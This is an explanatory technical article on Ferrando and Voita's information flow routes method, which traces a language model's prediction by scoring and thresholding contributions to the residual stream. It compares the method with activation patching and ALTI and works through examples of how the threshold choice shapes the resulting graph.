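# Information flow routes: tracing a language model's prediction by thresholding contributions to the residual stream

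## The problem: finding which parts of a model a prediction used

Information flow routes are graphs that trace a language model's prediction back through the model's internal computation. Each graph covers a single prediction and shows only the input words and internal components that contributed most to it. Ferrando and Voita (2024) introduced the method in *Information Flow Routes* as a faster and more general alternative to experiments in which researchers alter a model's internal values and observe how its output changes. The work is part of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer neural networks into parts a person can understand.

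Much of that field's work on language models has used one unfinished sentence: "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The natural next word is "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues studied how GPT-2 Small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, predicts this word. They called the task indirect object identification, because Mary is the indirect object of "gave".

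### One prompt through a transformer

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which may be whole words or fragments of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct needs four tokens for "Colosseum" (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). In the Mary and John prompt, each word is one token and so is the comma, for a total of 14. The model turns every token into a vector, a list of hundreds of numbers in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. In GPT-2, this starting vector is the sum of a vector for the token and a vector for its position in the text.

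The vectors then pass through GPT-2 Small's 12 layers. Each layer consists of an attention block followed by a feed-forward block. The attention block contains 12 attention heads that work in parallel. At each position, a head distributes weights that add up to 1 over only that position and earlier ones. It then copies transformed information from those positions in proportion to the weights. The feed-forward block transforms the vector at each position separately. Information about "Mary", the second token, can therefore reach the final "to" only through attention heads.

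When the vector x at some position enters a layer, the attention block adds its output to give x + Attn, and the feed-forward block then adds its own output to that sum. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) made these additions central to their account of transformers, the architecture that GPT-2 shares with nearly all current language models. They call the running vector the residual stream and define it as the sum of the original embedding (the starting vector) and the outputs of all previous layers. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by a matrix to get a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. It then converts the scores into probabilities, and "Mary" should have the highest.

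The final vector is thus a sum whose terms we can write down, so it makes sense to ask what each one contributed. Constant bias terms aside, GPT-2 Small computes it from 157 vectors: the starting vector, 144 head outputs and 12 feed-forward outputs. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) show in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* that the logits break up in the same way, with one term per component, if we simplify by treating the model's rescaling of vectors as fixed. Each head output is itself a sum over the tokens the head copied from. There are 14 of these at the last position, so the 144 heads contribute 2,016 pieces there.

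Finding which parts a prediction used is harder than it looks from the arithmetic, partly because vectors can cancel. Wang and colleagues found heads in GPT-2 Small that write in the opposite direction to the names they attend to, which lowers the score of "Mary". Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components erase what earlier layers wrote by adding its negative. Components can also influence the prediction indirectly. For example, a head may record at the second "John" that this name has occurred before. That head adds nothing to the vector at the final "to", but a later head can read the record and carry it forward. A full account therefore has to trace backwards from each large contributor to whatever contributed to it.

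### Large attention weights, small contributions

Attention weights look like a ready-made answer. A head that puts most of its weight on "Mary" seems to have used "Mary", and for years many researchers read the weights in this way. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, showed what goes wrong by rewriting the output of a head as

output = α₁f(x₁) + α₂f(x₂) + … + αₙf(xₙ)

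where α is the weight on each source token and f(x) is that token's vector after the head has transformed it. The weight is one factor and the length of f(x) is the other. Suppose a head at the final "to" gives "When" a weight of 0.8 and "Mary" a weight of 0.2, and suppose the transformed vectors have lengths 0.1 and 2. Then "When" adds a vector of length 0.08 and "Mary" adds one of length 0.4, five times as much from a quarter of the weight.

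Kobayashi and colleagues measured both factors in BERT, an earlier transformer that fills in masked words, on 992 passages from Wikipedia. BERT's heads put very large weights on punctuation and on the special markers that open a passage or separate two passages, but the vectors those weights multiplied were short. For the separator marker, weight and length had a rank correlation of −0.69, so the heads tended to give it more weight where its vector was shorter. This fits an earlier finding, which they cite, that changing the weights on the separator did not affect BERT's predictions. For ordinary tokens the correlation was only −0.06, so the weights are not systematically misleading there, although the length of the transformed vector still varied, typically between 0.78 and 1.22 times its average.

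In models that generate text, the first token acts like the separator. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) documents heads that give it far more weight than any other token, while its value vector (the token's vector partway through the head's transformation) is much shorter than the rest. Researchers call such tokens attention sinks. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) finds the same pattern in five newer open-weight models from the Gemma, LLaMA and Mistral families, where the first token's value vector is, at the median, 5% to 30% of the length of a typical one in the same head.

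Sinks cannot all be discounted, because removing some of them changes the output much more than removing others, and the attention weights alone do not show which are which. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) examines sinks among the image tokens of models that process both pictures and text. In most of the models with such sinks, they took between 29% and 77% of the attention within the image and supplied 3% to 16% of the length of the output, and removing them barely changed the output's direction. In some layers of Gemma-4, however, the sinks had value vectors of ordinary size, and removing them changed the output's direction sharply.

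A vector's direction also matters. *Contribution Weights* (2026) finds that the first token's value vector tends to point against those of the other tokens, so the little it adds partly cancels what they add. A head's output is then shortest when some attention weight still falls on other tokens, rather than when the first token takes all of it. A good measure of contribution should therefore compare both the length and direction of each vector with those of the total it was added to.

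### Circuits and activation patching

When Ferrando and Voita began, researchers usually looked for the parts behind a prediction by searching for a circuit, rather than by measuring contributions. Wang and colleagues treat the model as a graph whose nodes are terms in its computation, such as attention heads, and whose edges are the interactions between them. A circuit is a subgraph responsible for some behaviour, such as completing the Mary and John sentence. The circuit they found for that task has 26 attention heads.

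The main tool for finding circuits is activation patching, which replaces an internal value with the value it takes on a different input and measures the change in output. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) sets out the procedure step by step. Patching requires a contrastive template, a version of the prompt altered so that the behaviour under study is absent. For the Mary and John sentence, Wang and colleagues used three unrelated names, as in "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to". The grammar is the same, but no name repeats and no single name is the right answer.

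The researcher runs the model on the three-name prompt and saves the output of one component, such as a head. The researcher then runs the model on the original prompt, replacing that head's output with the saved one and recomputing everything downstream, and measures the gap between the logits of "Mary" and "John". Wang and colleagues report that this gap averages 3.56 in the unaltered model over 100,000 such sentences. A gap of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. If the gap shrinks after the patch, the head's original output carried information that distinguishes the original prompt from the three-name version.

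Patching in this direction tests whether a component is necessary. The reverse experiment, which copies a value from the original run into the three-name run, tests whether the component is sufficient to restore the behaviour. The results can differ, as in Heimersheim and Nanda's example of two components that the model needs jointly. Damaging either one breaks the behaviour, but restoring only one does not bring it back.

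Patching takes many forward passes, or complete runs of the model. A single patch needs three: one on each prompt and one with the replacement in place. Each further component needs another pass, which makes 144 for the heads of GPT-2 Small, or 2,016 if the researcher patches each head separately at each of the 14 positions. Testing connections between components takes even more computation. Wang and colleagues devised path patching for this, which confines the effect of a patch to chosen components downstream. It involves four forward passes, and they averaged the results over more than 200 pairs of prompts. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) introduced ACDC, an algorithm that carries out the patching experiments automatically. This saves the researcher's time, but the passes must still be run, and Ferrando and colleagues judge their number impractical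 for large models. Methods that estimate the effect of patches from gradients need much less computation. One of them, edge attribution patching, scores every connection with two forward passes and one backward pass, but because it approximates patching, it still needs a second prompt to compare with.

The choice of that second prompt determines what the experiment can find. Heimersheim and Nanda list several ways to alter the Mary and John sentence. Changing the names but keeping their arrangement reveals where the model represents the names, and swapping the giver and receiver reveals what it tracks about the indirect object. In another of their examples, comparing "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of" identifies components that handle the two people, but misses any that register that the answer should be a country, because both prompts require those equally.

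Heimersheim and Nanda regard this selectivity as the main advantage of patching, since it lets a researcher vary one property while holding the others fixed. Ferrando and Voita think it makes patching fragile, because the results depend on the chosen template. The first view seems right for a researcher with a precise question about a specific task. But patching offers little help with an arbitrary sentence from a web page, because nobody has written a contrastive version and it may not be clear what to change.

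Any method that intervenes can also underestimate a component's effect, because other components may compensate for the change. Wang and colleagues identified three heads that copy the correct name to the end of the sentence. When they disabled all three at once, the gap between "Mary" and "John" fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. A small change in output therefore does not prove that a component was unused in the original run. Heimersheim and Nanda note that compensation is usually partial, so the component's effect remains visible but looks smaller than it was.

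### The 2024 proposal

Javier Ferrando, a researcher at the Universitat Politècnica de Catalunya and then an intern at Meta AI, and Elena Voita of Meta proposed measuring contributions instead of intervening. They released a preprint in early 2024 and published the work that November at EMNLP 2024, the Conference on Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing. Their method runs the model once on a prompt and saves the internal vectors. It starts from the final vector, which is a sum of other vectors, scores each of those by how close it is to the total, and keeps the ones whose share exceeds a chosen threshold. It then repeats this step from every point it has kept, moving down through the layers towards the input tokens. The parts it keeps are the information flow routes for that prediction.

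The procedure needs no contrastive template, so it applies to any prompt. It also doesn't intervene on the model, so other heads have no change to compensate for. Ferrando and Voita say it is about 100 times faster than ACDC.

However, the routes differ from patching in what they measure. They include components that would contribute to almost any sentence, which a comparison with the three-name prompt would cancel out, though Ferrando and Voita can also make that comparison by extracting routes for both prompts. More importantly, the method selects components by their share of a sum, not by their effect on the output. It would keep a head that adds a large vector even if later layers don't use it, and it could drop a small vector, below the threshold, that changes the prediction from "John" to "Mary".

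## How the graph is computed from one forward pass

### Nodes and edges

The full graph covers everything the model computed on a prompt. Its nodes are residual-stream vectors. Each token has a node for its starting vector, before the first layer, and two nodes in every layer, one after the attention block and one after the feed-forward block. GPT-2 Small has 12 layers and the Mary and John prompt has 14 tokens, so the graph has 336 nodes plus 14 for the starting vectors.

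In any layer, the attention block at the final "to" brings in vectors from all 14 positions, so 14 attention edges run to the node after the block, one from each position's node at the end of the previous layer. A residual edge to the same node adds the previous vector at "to" unchanged. Two edges run from this node to the node at the end of the layer, another residual edge and a feed-forward edge that carries the output of the feed-forward block. Earlier positions have fewer attention edges. For example, "Mary", in second position, has two.

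For this prompt, each layer has 147 edges and the whole model has 1,764. An attention edge combines the outputs of 12 heads. A sub-edge is the part that one head carries from one source token, and there are 15,120 of them.

GPT-2 Small's graph has the same shape for every 14-token prompt. The vectors carried along the edges differ between prompts, and Ferrando and Voita use them to decide which edges to keep. The ordinary forward pass already produces the vectors for the residual and feed-forward edges. The vectors for the attention edges need extra computation, because each head mixes its source tokens before adding its output to the residual stream.

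### One vector for each head and source token

A head in GPT-2 takes the vector xⱼ of each source token j at the end of the previous layer, normalizes it, and multiplies it by a value matrix Wᵥ, which reduces it from 768 numbers to 64. The head then computes a weighted sum of the results over all source tokens. A typical implementation concatenates the outputs of the 12 heads and multiplies the result by one large output matrix. Ferrando and Voita follow Kobayashi and colleagues in rearranging these operations so that each source token gets its own vector.

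Information Flow Routes treats the attention weights as constants, fixed at the values they took on this prompt. A head computes these weights by comparing the vector at the current position with the vectors at all the source positions, so they depend on the input in a complicated way. Holding them fixed makes the head's output a plain weighted sum. As a result, a token gets no credit for changing where a head attends. Suppose information about the repeated "John" reaches the final "to" and makes a later head attend to "Mary" instead of "John". The vector from "Mary" then gets the credit for what the head adds, and the information about "John" counts only for its own share of the vector at "to".

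Layer normalization, the rescaling step, needs similar treatment. It computes

LN(x) = γ ⊙ (x − μ)/σ + β

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the numbers in x, γ and β are vectors that the model learned in training, and ⊙ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. Subtracting the mean and multiplying by γ are linear operations. Dividing by σ isn't, because σ depends on x: if x doubles, so does σ, and the output stays the same. With σ fixed at its value for this prompt, the whole step reduces to xL + β, where L is a fixed matrix. Llama 2 uses a variant called RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square of the numbers, and fixing that divisor has the same effect.

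The last step concerns the output matrix. It splits into 12 slices, one per head, and multiplying each head's output by its own slice and adding the results gives the same answer as joining the outputs first. Nothing nonlinear now stands between a head's value matrix and its slice Wₒ of the output matrix, so the two merge into a single matrix, Wₒᵥ = WᵥWₒ. For head h, the transformed vector of source token j is

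fʰ(xⱼ) = xⱼ L Wʰₒᵥ

and the sub-edge carries αʰⱼ fʰ(xⱼ), where αʰⱼ is the attention weight.

These steps don't change any number in the forward pass. The sub-edges add up to the attention block's output, except for bias terms, which Ferrando and Voita's formula omits. Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, carry the biases through the same derivation. Most of them end up in a constant vector for each head, which the head multiplies by each source token's attention weight. Since the weights sum to 1, these products add up to the same vector for every prompt, so omitting them loses little. Llama models have no biases in their attention blocks.

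At the final "to", the node after each attention block is the sum of 169 vectors. One is the previous residual vector, and the other 168 are sub-edges, one for each combination of the 12 heads and 14 source tokens. The node at the end of each layer is the sum of two vectors.

### Proximity and importance

Suppose that vectors z₁, z₂, … zₘ enter a node and add up to y. Ferrando and Voita score each one by how close it lies to the sum:

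proximity(zⱼ, y) = max(‖y‖₁ − ‖zⱼ − y‖₁, 0)

importance(zⱼ, y) = proximity(zⱼ, y) / [proximity(z₁, y) + … + proximity(zₘ, y)]

The L1 length ‖y‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of y's coordinates, and ‖zⱼ − y‖₁ is the L1 distance between zⱼ and y. Proximity is highest, at ‖y‖₁, when zⱼ equals y, and it is 0 when zⱼ is at least as far from y as the zero vector is. The importances at each node add up to 1.

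We can also read the proximity as the amount by which the sum would get shorter if we removed zⱼ, leaving y − zⱼ. *Harmonic Circuit* (2026), which builds on information flow routes to study models of symbolic music, defines contributions this way.

For example, a node might have three incoming vectors, (3, 1, 0), (1, 0, 2) and (0, −1, 0). They add up to (4, 0, 2), which has an L1 length of 6. The distance from (3, 1, 0) to the sum is 1 + 1 + 2 = 4, so its proximity is 6 − 4 = 2. The distance from (1, 0, 2) is 3, so its proximity is 6 − 3 = 3. The distance from (0, −1, 0) is 4 + 1 + 2 = 7, which exceeds 6, so the formula sets its proximity to zero. Dividing each proximity by their total, 5, gives importances of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.

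Because L1 lengths are sums over coordinates, we can see where each score comes from. In each coordinate, a vector gains or loses the difference between the size of the sum and its own distance from the sum:

| Incoming vector | First coordinate | Second coordinate | Third coordinate | Total | Proximity | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1, 0) | +3 | −1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0.4 |
| (1, 0, 2) | +1 | 0 | +2 | 3 | 3 | 0.6 |
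| (0, −1, 0) | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

The sum's first coordinate is 4, and (3, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 2) get full credit for the 3 and the 1 they supply. (1, 0, 2) also supplies all of the third coordinate. In the second coordinate, (3, 1, 0) writes 1 and (0, −1, 0) writes −1, which sum to 0. Each loses a point there because it is one unit away from that sum.

So (0, −1, 0) has an importance of zero even though it erased the second coordinate. Without it, the sum would be (4, 1, 2), and (3, 1, 0) would have an importance of 4/7, ahead of 3/7 for (1, 0, 2). Including it reverses that order. Elhage and colleagues suspected that some components erase what earlier layers wrote. If they do, this is a weakness of the method, because the routes will tend to leave out components that mostly cancel other contributions.

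A vector gets full credit for its value in a coordinate if that value has the same sign as the sum there and is no larger in magnitude. Beyond that point, it loses one unit of credit for each unit of overshoot, reaching zero at twice the sum. If the vectors don't cancel in any coordinate, each vector's importance is its share of the total L1 length.

The importances can be undefined when the vectors entering a node largely cancel. For example, if 8 and −4 enter a node with a single coordinate, the sum is 4 and both proximities are zero, so each importance is zero divided by zero. In a real model, this would require similar cancellation across much of a vector with hundreds of coordinates.

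The measure comes from ALTI (Aggregation of Layer-wise Token-to-token Interactions), a method that Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022) developed for BERT and similar models in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*. They preferred distance to the vector lengths used by Kobayashi and colleagues because length ignores direction. They chose L1 over Euclidean distance because a few coordinates in these models have extremely large values, and squaring them lets them dominate the Euclidean distance.

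They tested both choices by ranking the words of a text with ALTI, deleting the highest-ranked words, and measuring how far the probability of the predicted class fell. A larger fall means the ranking was better at finding words the model needed. For BERT on short sentences with a positive or negative sentiment, the fall averaged 0.134 with vector lengths, 0.300 with Euclidean distance and 0.317 with L1 distance. L1 beat Euclidean distance in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, often by a small margin, so most of the improvement came from replacing vector lengths with distances. These experiments ranked words for classification models, so they are only indirect evidence that the measure suits individual heads in a model that generates text.

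L1 distance also makes the scores depend on the choice of coordinate axes. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) add up to (1, 1) and have an importance of 0.5 each. If we rotate them by 45 degrees, they become roughly (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), with a sum of (0, 1.41). Each vector's L1 distance from the sum is now 1.41, which equals the sum's L1 length, so both proximities are zero, even though the rotation doesn't change the vectors' positions relative to each other.

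### The effect of splitting a block

Importance scores also depend on how finely we divide a block. Suppose a node with one coordinate receives 3 from the residual stream, 5 from one attention head and −4 from another, for a total of 4. If we treat the two heads as a single block, the block adds 1. Its proximity is 1 and the residual stream's is 3, so the block's importance is 1/(1 + 3) = 0.25.

If the two heads are scored separately, the head that writes 5 overshoots the total by 1, so its proximity is 3. The head that writes −4 has a proximity of 0, and the residual's proximity is still 3. The first head's importance is therefore 0.5, twice that of the whole block it belongs to.

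Both figures are correct for the node. The block's net effect was small because one head mostly cancelled another's large contribution. The figures differ only because of this cancellation. If each head had written 0.5, each would score 0.125, and their total would match the block's 0.25.

Ferrando and Voita use the fine division. They compute the importance of every sub-edge, discard the weak ones, and add up the rest that connect the same two nodes to get the importance of the attention edge. For the edge from a position to itself, they also add the importance of the residual connection. If both heads in the example copied from "Mary", the edge from "Mary" would have an importance of 0.5, although the heads together contributed only 1 out of 4.

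*Harmonic Circuit* takes the coarser approach of adding up the outputs of all heads for each source token before scoring the sum. For the same two heads, this gives a proximity of 1 instead of 3. ALTI also sums across heads, and it adds the residual vector for the edge from a position to itself. The coarser approach is better for measuring how much one token received from another, but it can't identify the heads responsible. Ferrando and Voita needed to identify those heads to compare their routes with known circuits.

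Ferrando and Voita leave feed-forward blocks whole. These could be split too, since the output of a feed-forward block can be written as a sum of vectors, one for each of its neurons, as Ferrando and colleagues do in their primer. Feed-forward edges generally have higher importance than individual heads, which Ferrando and Voita expected because a head is only a small part of its block. So a feed-forward block with an importance of 0.3 has not necessarily contributed more than an attention block whose heads have an importance of 0.03 each.

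### The backward search

With a score for every edge, the routes come from a simple search:

1. Run the model once on the prompt and save its internal vectors and attention weights.
2. Start a list of nodes to examine, with only the final vector on it. For the Mary and John prompt, this is the node at the last "to" after layer 12.
3. For each node on the list, compute the importance of every edge that enters it. Add the edges that exceed the threshold τ to the graph, and put the nodes they come from on a new list.
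4. Replace the old list with the new one and repeat step 3 until no nodes are left.

In the first round, the search examines two edges, the feed-forward edge and the residual edge of layer 12. Their importances add up to 1, so at least one is 0.5 or more, and the search continues for any threshold below 0.5. Both edges come from the same node, the vector at "to" after the attention block of layer 12.

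The second round examines the 169 vectors that enter that node. If only the edges from "Mary" and from "to" itself exceed the threshold, the new list contains the nodes for those two tokens at the end of layer 11. The search skips the other 12 tokens at that level but may still reach them in earlier layers. For instance, "John" in layer 6 could be important for "to" in layer 7.

If several edges lead down to the same node, the search examines that node only once. Each round moves down by one block, so after at most 24 rounds the search reaches the starting vectors, which have no incoming edges. The whole computation is arithmetic on saved vectors, without gradients or further runs of the model, which is most of the reason the method is faster than patching.

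### Local shares and products of shares

Each edge's importance is its share of the total contribution to the node it enters. Once the search reaches a node, the importances of its incoming edges don't depend on how much that node contributed to the nodes above it. Ferrando and Voita took the scoring formula from ALTI but left out its method for combining scores across layers.

ALTI arranges the contributions between tokens in each layer as a matrix C, with a row for each receiving token and a column for each source token. It then multiplies the matrices of all the layers:

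R = Cᴸ · … · C² · C¹

An entry of R estimates how much of an input token ended up in a final vector. It is the product of the shares along each path between the two, summed over all paths. This method comes from attention rollout, which multiplied attention weights and assumed that the residual connection always accounts for half of each vector. ALTI replaced the attention weights and the fixed half with measured contributions, but it covers only attention blocks, not feed-forward blocks.

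The two approaches can give very different results for the same path. Suppose "Mary" supplies 0.2 of the vector at the second "John" in layer 3, and that "John" supplies 0.1 of the vector at "to" in layer 8. Multiplying these shares gives the path 0.02, which the residual steps in between reduce further. The backward search compares 0.1 and 0.2 with the threshold separately. At a threshold of 0.04, it would keep both edges if it also kept the residual edges that link them to each other and to the final vector. An edge low in the graph can therefore have high importance even if very little of what it carried reached the final vector, so an edge's importance does not measure its share of the prediction.

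Products have their own problems, because the number of paths grows enormously with distance. According to *RIFT* (2026), a model with 28 layers has 28 paths to a token from the one just before it and about 3 × 10²⁷ from a token 100 positions back. When a method adds up all the products, many weak paths can give early tokens a high score just because of their position. The results in *RIFT* suggest that content mostly travels along a few strong paths, which is encouraging for methods that discard weak edges. But its proposed measure, which treats the model like an electrical network, still takes account of all the connections between a token and the prediction, so the results don't show that purely local shares are enough.

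*InTraVisTo* (2025), a visualization tool for transformers, also searches backwards from the top of the model, but it keeps track of the amounts. It divides the flow arriving at each component among the components below, in proportion to their contributions, so a component that receives 10% of the flow can pass down no more than 10%. The resulting diagram shows each component's share of the total, which the graph of information flow routes does not show.

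Ferrando and Voita say they adopted ALTI's formula because it is simple and easy to implement, and because it had already proved useful for detecting hallucinations in machine translation. *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* (2022) had applied ALTI to translation models to separate the influence of the source sentence from that of the words already translated.

### No target token

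The search runs from the final vector back to the starting vectors and never uses the matrix that converts the final vector into logits. The routes therefore show how the model built its final vector, which determines the logits of every token. They are the same whether a researcher wants to know why "Mary" scored highly or why "John" did not.

The difference matters because a large part of the final vector may have little bearing on a particular choice. The earlier vectors (3, 1, 0), (1, 0, 2) and (0, −1, 0) add up to (4, 0, 2). If this is the final vector, and the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John" equals the third coordinate minus the second, then "Mary" leads by 2. The vector (1, 0, 2) contributes 2 to this lead. The vector (3, 1, 0), with an importance of 0.4, contributes −1, and (0, −1, 0), with an importance of zero, contributes 1. A threshold between 0 and 0.4 would therefore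 keep a vector that reduces the lead and drop one that increases it.

ALTI has the same limitation. It ignores the classifier on top of the model, as Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge, so it cannot explain each possible answer separately. Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues designed ALTI-Logit, introduced in 2023, to do this. The researcher chooses a token, and the method calculates how much each vector that attention brings to the final position raises or lowers that token's logit. These amounts can be added together because logits are linear in the final vector.

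The vector for a word in a middle layer already contains information from other words, so ALTI-Logit uses ALTI's products to divide the amount each vector adds to the logit among the input tokens. In an example from Ferrando and colleagues, the model predicts "time" after a phrase that contains "upon". Two intermediate vectors add 10 and 4 to the logit of "time". "Upon" makes up half of the first vector and a quarter of the second, so it gets credit for 10 × ½ + 4 × ¼ = 6.

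To explain a choice between two tokens, the researcher subtracts the scores for one from the scores for the other. For the sentence "A report about the Impressionists has", the difference shows which words made GPT-2 Small prefer "has" to "have". ALTI-Logit attributes most of this preference to "report", the singular noun that the verb must agree with, although the plural "Impressionists" is closer to the verb.

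The same paper tested whether the highest-scoring words were the ones expected from the grammar or the task. The score was 1 divided by the rank of the first expected word, averaged over many sentences. On indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small, ALTI-Logit scored a perfect 1.0, compared with 0.865 for deleting one word at a time and 0.245 for a random ranking. Results on other tasks were mixed. In the subject-verb sentences where the relevant noun was farthest from the verb, tracing the credit back through the layers raised the score from 0.454 to 0.566. In some sentences where the relevant word came immediately before the prediction, it lowered the score from 0.737 to 0.646. Where the choice depended on the word "even", as in "Even Danielle also leaves", ALTI-Logit scored 0.417, below the 0.599 expected by chance. A low score may reflect how the model makes its prediction rather than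 a fault in the method, since a model can reach the right answer by relying on words other than the expected ones.

ALTI-Logit holds attention weights and standard deviations constant, as Ferrando and Voita do, so it too gives a token no credit for redirecting a head's attention. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) extended it to the Llama family, which required changes for RMSNorm and for attention heads that share value vectors. ALTI-Logit outputs scores for tokens, layers and heads. A researcher who wants a graph of the connections between them, without choosing a token first, would still need information flow routes.

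## How the threshold changes the graph

Ferrando and Voita keep only edges whose importance exceeds the threshold τ. The importances at a node add up to 1, so fewer than 1/τ edges can remain there: at most 24 at τ = 0.04 and at most 99 at τ = 0.01. The node after an attention block at the final "to" receives 169 vectors, so a threshold of 0.04 removes at least 145 of them and a threshold of 0.01 removes at least 70.

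This limit applies to each node separately, so the whole graph can still be large. Each edge's share is relative to the node it feeds, so a threshold of τ = 0.04 keeps a chain of four edges with shares of 0.05 each, even though the first edge accounts for only 0.05⁴, or 0.00000625, of the node at the top. The same threshold drops an edge that directly supplies 0.03 of the top node, a share 4,800 times as large.

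Lowering τ never removes edges. The importances don't depend on τ, so the graph at 0.03 contains every edge in the graph at 0.04, and the graph at 0.01 contains every edge in both. But a small decrease in τ can add many edges at once. Suppose the second "John" supplies 0.035 of the vector at "to" in layer 8, and no other edge would lead the search to the second "John" in the layers below. At τ = 0.04, the search never reaches the second "John", so the graph also lacks everything that fed into it, even strong edges such as one of 0.3 from the first "John". At τ = 0.03, the search follows the 0.035 edge and adds the whole branch below it.

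A claim that some connection is missing is therefore most convincing at a low threshold. *Represented Is Not Computed* (2026) tests such a claim with a different method, which keeps an attention connection if removing it lowers the model's accuracy. The circuit it found seemed to handle the parts of a problem separately and combine them only near the output. An earlier connection between the parts might have fallen just below the threshold, so the study repeated the search with nine combinations of settings for each of three random seeds. One such connection appeared in 3 of the 27 checks, all with the same seed and the loosest threshold.

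### Filtering before or after adding up the heads

An attention edge can combine sub-edges from several heads, so a researcher can apply τ to the sub-edges or to their sum. The order matters when many heads each bring a little from the same token. Suppose that at some node the residual connection has an importance of 0.60, one head reading "Mary" has 0.16, and twelve heads reading "John" have 0.02 each. With τ = 0.03, the two orders give different graphs:

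| Source | Sub-edges | Filter, then add | Add, then filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual connection | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| "Mary" | one of 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| "John" | twelve of 0.02 | removed | 0.24 |

Filtering the sub-edges before adding their importances deletes all twelve "John" sub-edges. The other two importances add up to 0.76, so dividing by this total rescales them to 0.79 and 0.21. Adding before filtering gives "John" an importance of 0.24, higher than that of "Mary".

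Ferrando and Voita filter first and then rescale. They say they noticed no significant differences in practice but give no figures, so we can't tell how often cases like this one occur. The two orders keep the same tokens whenever each important token has at least one strong head reading from it. Low thresholds also produce the same result in either order. At τ = 0.01, all twelve "John" sub-edges would pass, and both orders would give "John" 0.24.

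Filtering the sub-edges first makes the test on the combined edge redundant, because any sub-edge that survives already exceeds τ and rescaling can only increase it. A token therefore keeps its connection if at least one head contributes more than τ from it, and loses it otherwise, no matter how many heads read from that token.

This keeps weak heads, such as the twelve reading "John", from counting as active, but it also drops words whose contribution is spread across several heads. Rescaling also obscures how much the filter removed. In the table, 0.79 and 0.21 add up to 1, although the filter discarded 0.24 of the node.

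### Feed-forward blocks pass more easily

At τ = 0.04, a feed-forward block drops out of the graph only if the residual stream supplies at least 0.96 of the node they feed into, because the two are that node's only inputs. An attention block can drop out even when the residual stream supplies less than that, because the method splits the block into sub-edges and tests each one separately.

Suppose an attention block supplies 0.40 of the node at the final "to", split equally among its 168 sub-edges. Each has an importance of about 0.0024, so filtering first removes all of them, even at τ = 0.01. The graph would then show a feed-forward block with a share of 0.05 but omit an attention block with a share of 0.40. A real attention block would not spread its output so evenly, but filtering first is still biased against attention whenever several heads contribute.

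Ferrando and Voita suggest that one could set different thresholds for attention and feed-forward edges, but they did not try it. With colleagues, they also released an interactive program for exploring the routes, described in *LM Transparency Tool* (Tufanov, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024). It doesn't offer this option directly, because the function that builds its graph takes a single threshold. Splitting the feed-forward blocks into neurons wouldn't make them comparable to heads either, because each block has thousands of neurons and a threshold that suits heads could remove nearly all of them.

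A later study, *Time Course MechInterp* (Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025), did use different cutoffs for heads and feed-forward blocks, but applied them after extracting the routes. It extracted routes for 160 facts from the open-source model OLMo-7B, then classified components by how often they appeared in those routes. A head counted as general if it appeared for more than 10% of the tokens in a sentence, on average, while a feed-forward block needed more than 90%.

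Even with the stricter cutoff, most of the 32 feed-forward blocks counted as general. Nearly 60% of the heads in the fully trained model appeared too rarely to get a role. Hakimi and colleagues warn that their method may tend to classify feed-forward blocks as general because each block combines many neurons. They also report that varying the 10% frequency cutoff within a reasonable range left the overall trends unchanged. This doesn't test the importance threshold, which determines whether a component appears in the routes at all.

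### Larger models and longer prompts

The same τ is a stricter test where more vectors enter a node. In a model with H heads per layer, the n-th token receives Hn + 1 vectors at each attention block, counting the residual. If they all contributed equally, each would have an importance of 1/(Hn + 1). We can compare τ with this equal share for GPT-2 Small, which has 12 heads per layer, and for Llama 2-7B, which has 32:

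| Model | Token position | Incoming vectors | Equal share | 0.04 as a multiple of it | 0.01 as a multiple of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 2 | 25 | 0.04 | 1 | 0.25 |
| GPT-2 Small | 14 | 169 | 0.0059 | 6.8 | 1.7 |
| GPT-2 Small | 100 | 1,201 | 0.00083 | 48 | 12 |
| Llama 2-7B | 14 | 449 | 0.0022 | 18 | 4.5 |
| Llama 2-7B | 100 | 3,201 | 0.00031 | 128 | 32 |

The threshold's strictness varies even within one graph. At τ = 0.04, a vector must supply just over an equal share to pass at "Mary", the second token, and nearly seven times an equal share at the final "to".

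These figures are calculated from the formula rather than measured, and real contributions are far from equal. A head that puts almost all its weight on one token delivers its output through one sub-edge, however long the prompt is. The extra strictness should mainly affect heads that spread their weight over many tokens and groups of heads that do the same job. Still, if a larger model or a longer prompt gives a sparser graph at the same τ, this doesn't show that the model used fewer parts, because it may only have divided the work more finely.

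### The values in the original experiments

Ferrando and Voita used three thresholds:

- 0.04 for the graphs they drew of GPT-2 Small and OPT-125m, a Meta model with the same number of layers and heads
- 0.03 for measuring how often each head appears in the routes of GPT-2 Small
- 0.01 for both purposes in Llama 2-7B

The paper calls 0.01 small but doesn't explain how any of the three thresholds was chosen. Because GPT-2 Small and OPT-125m have the same number of heads, a given τ is equally strict for both on prompts of equal length.

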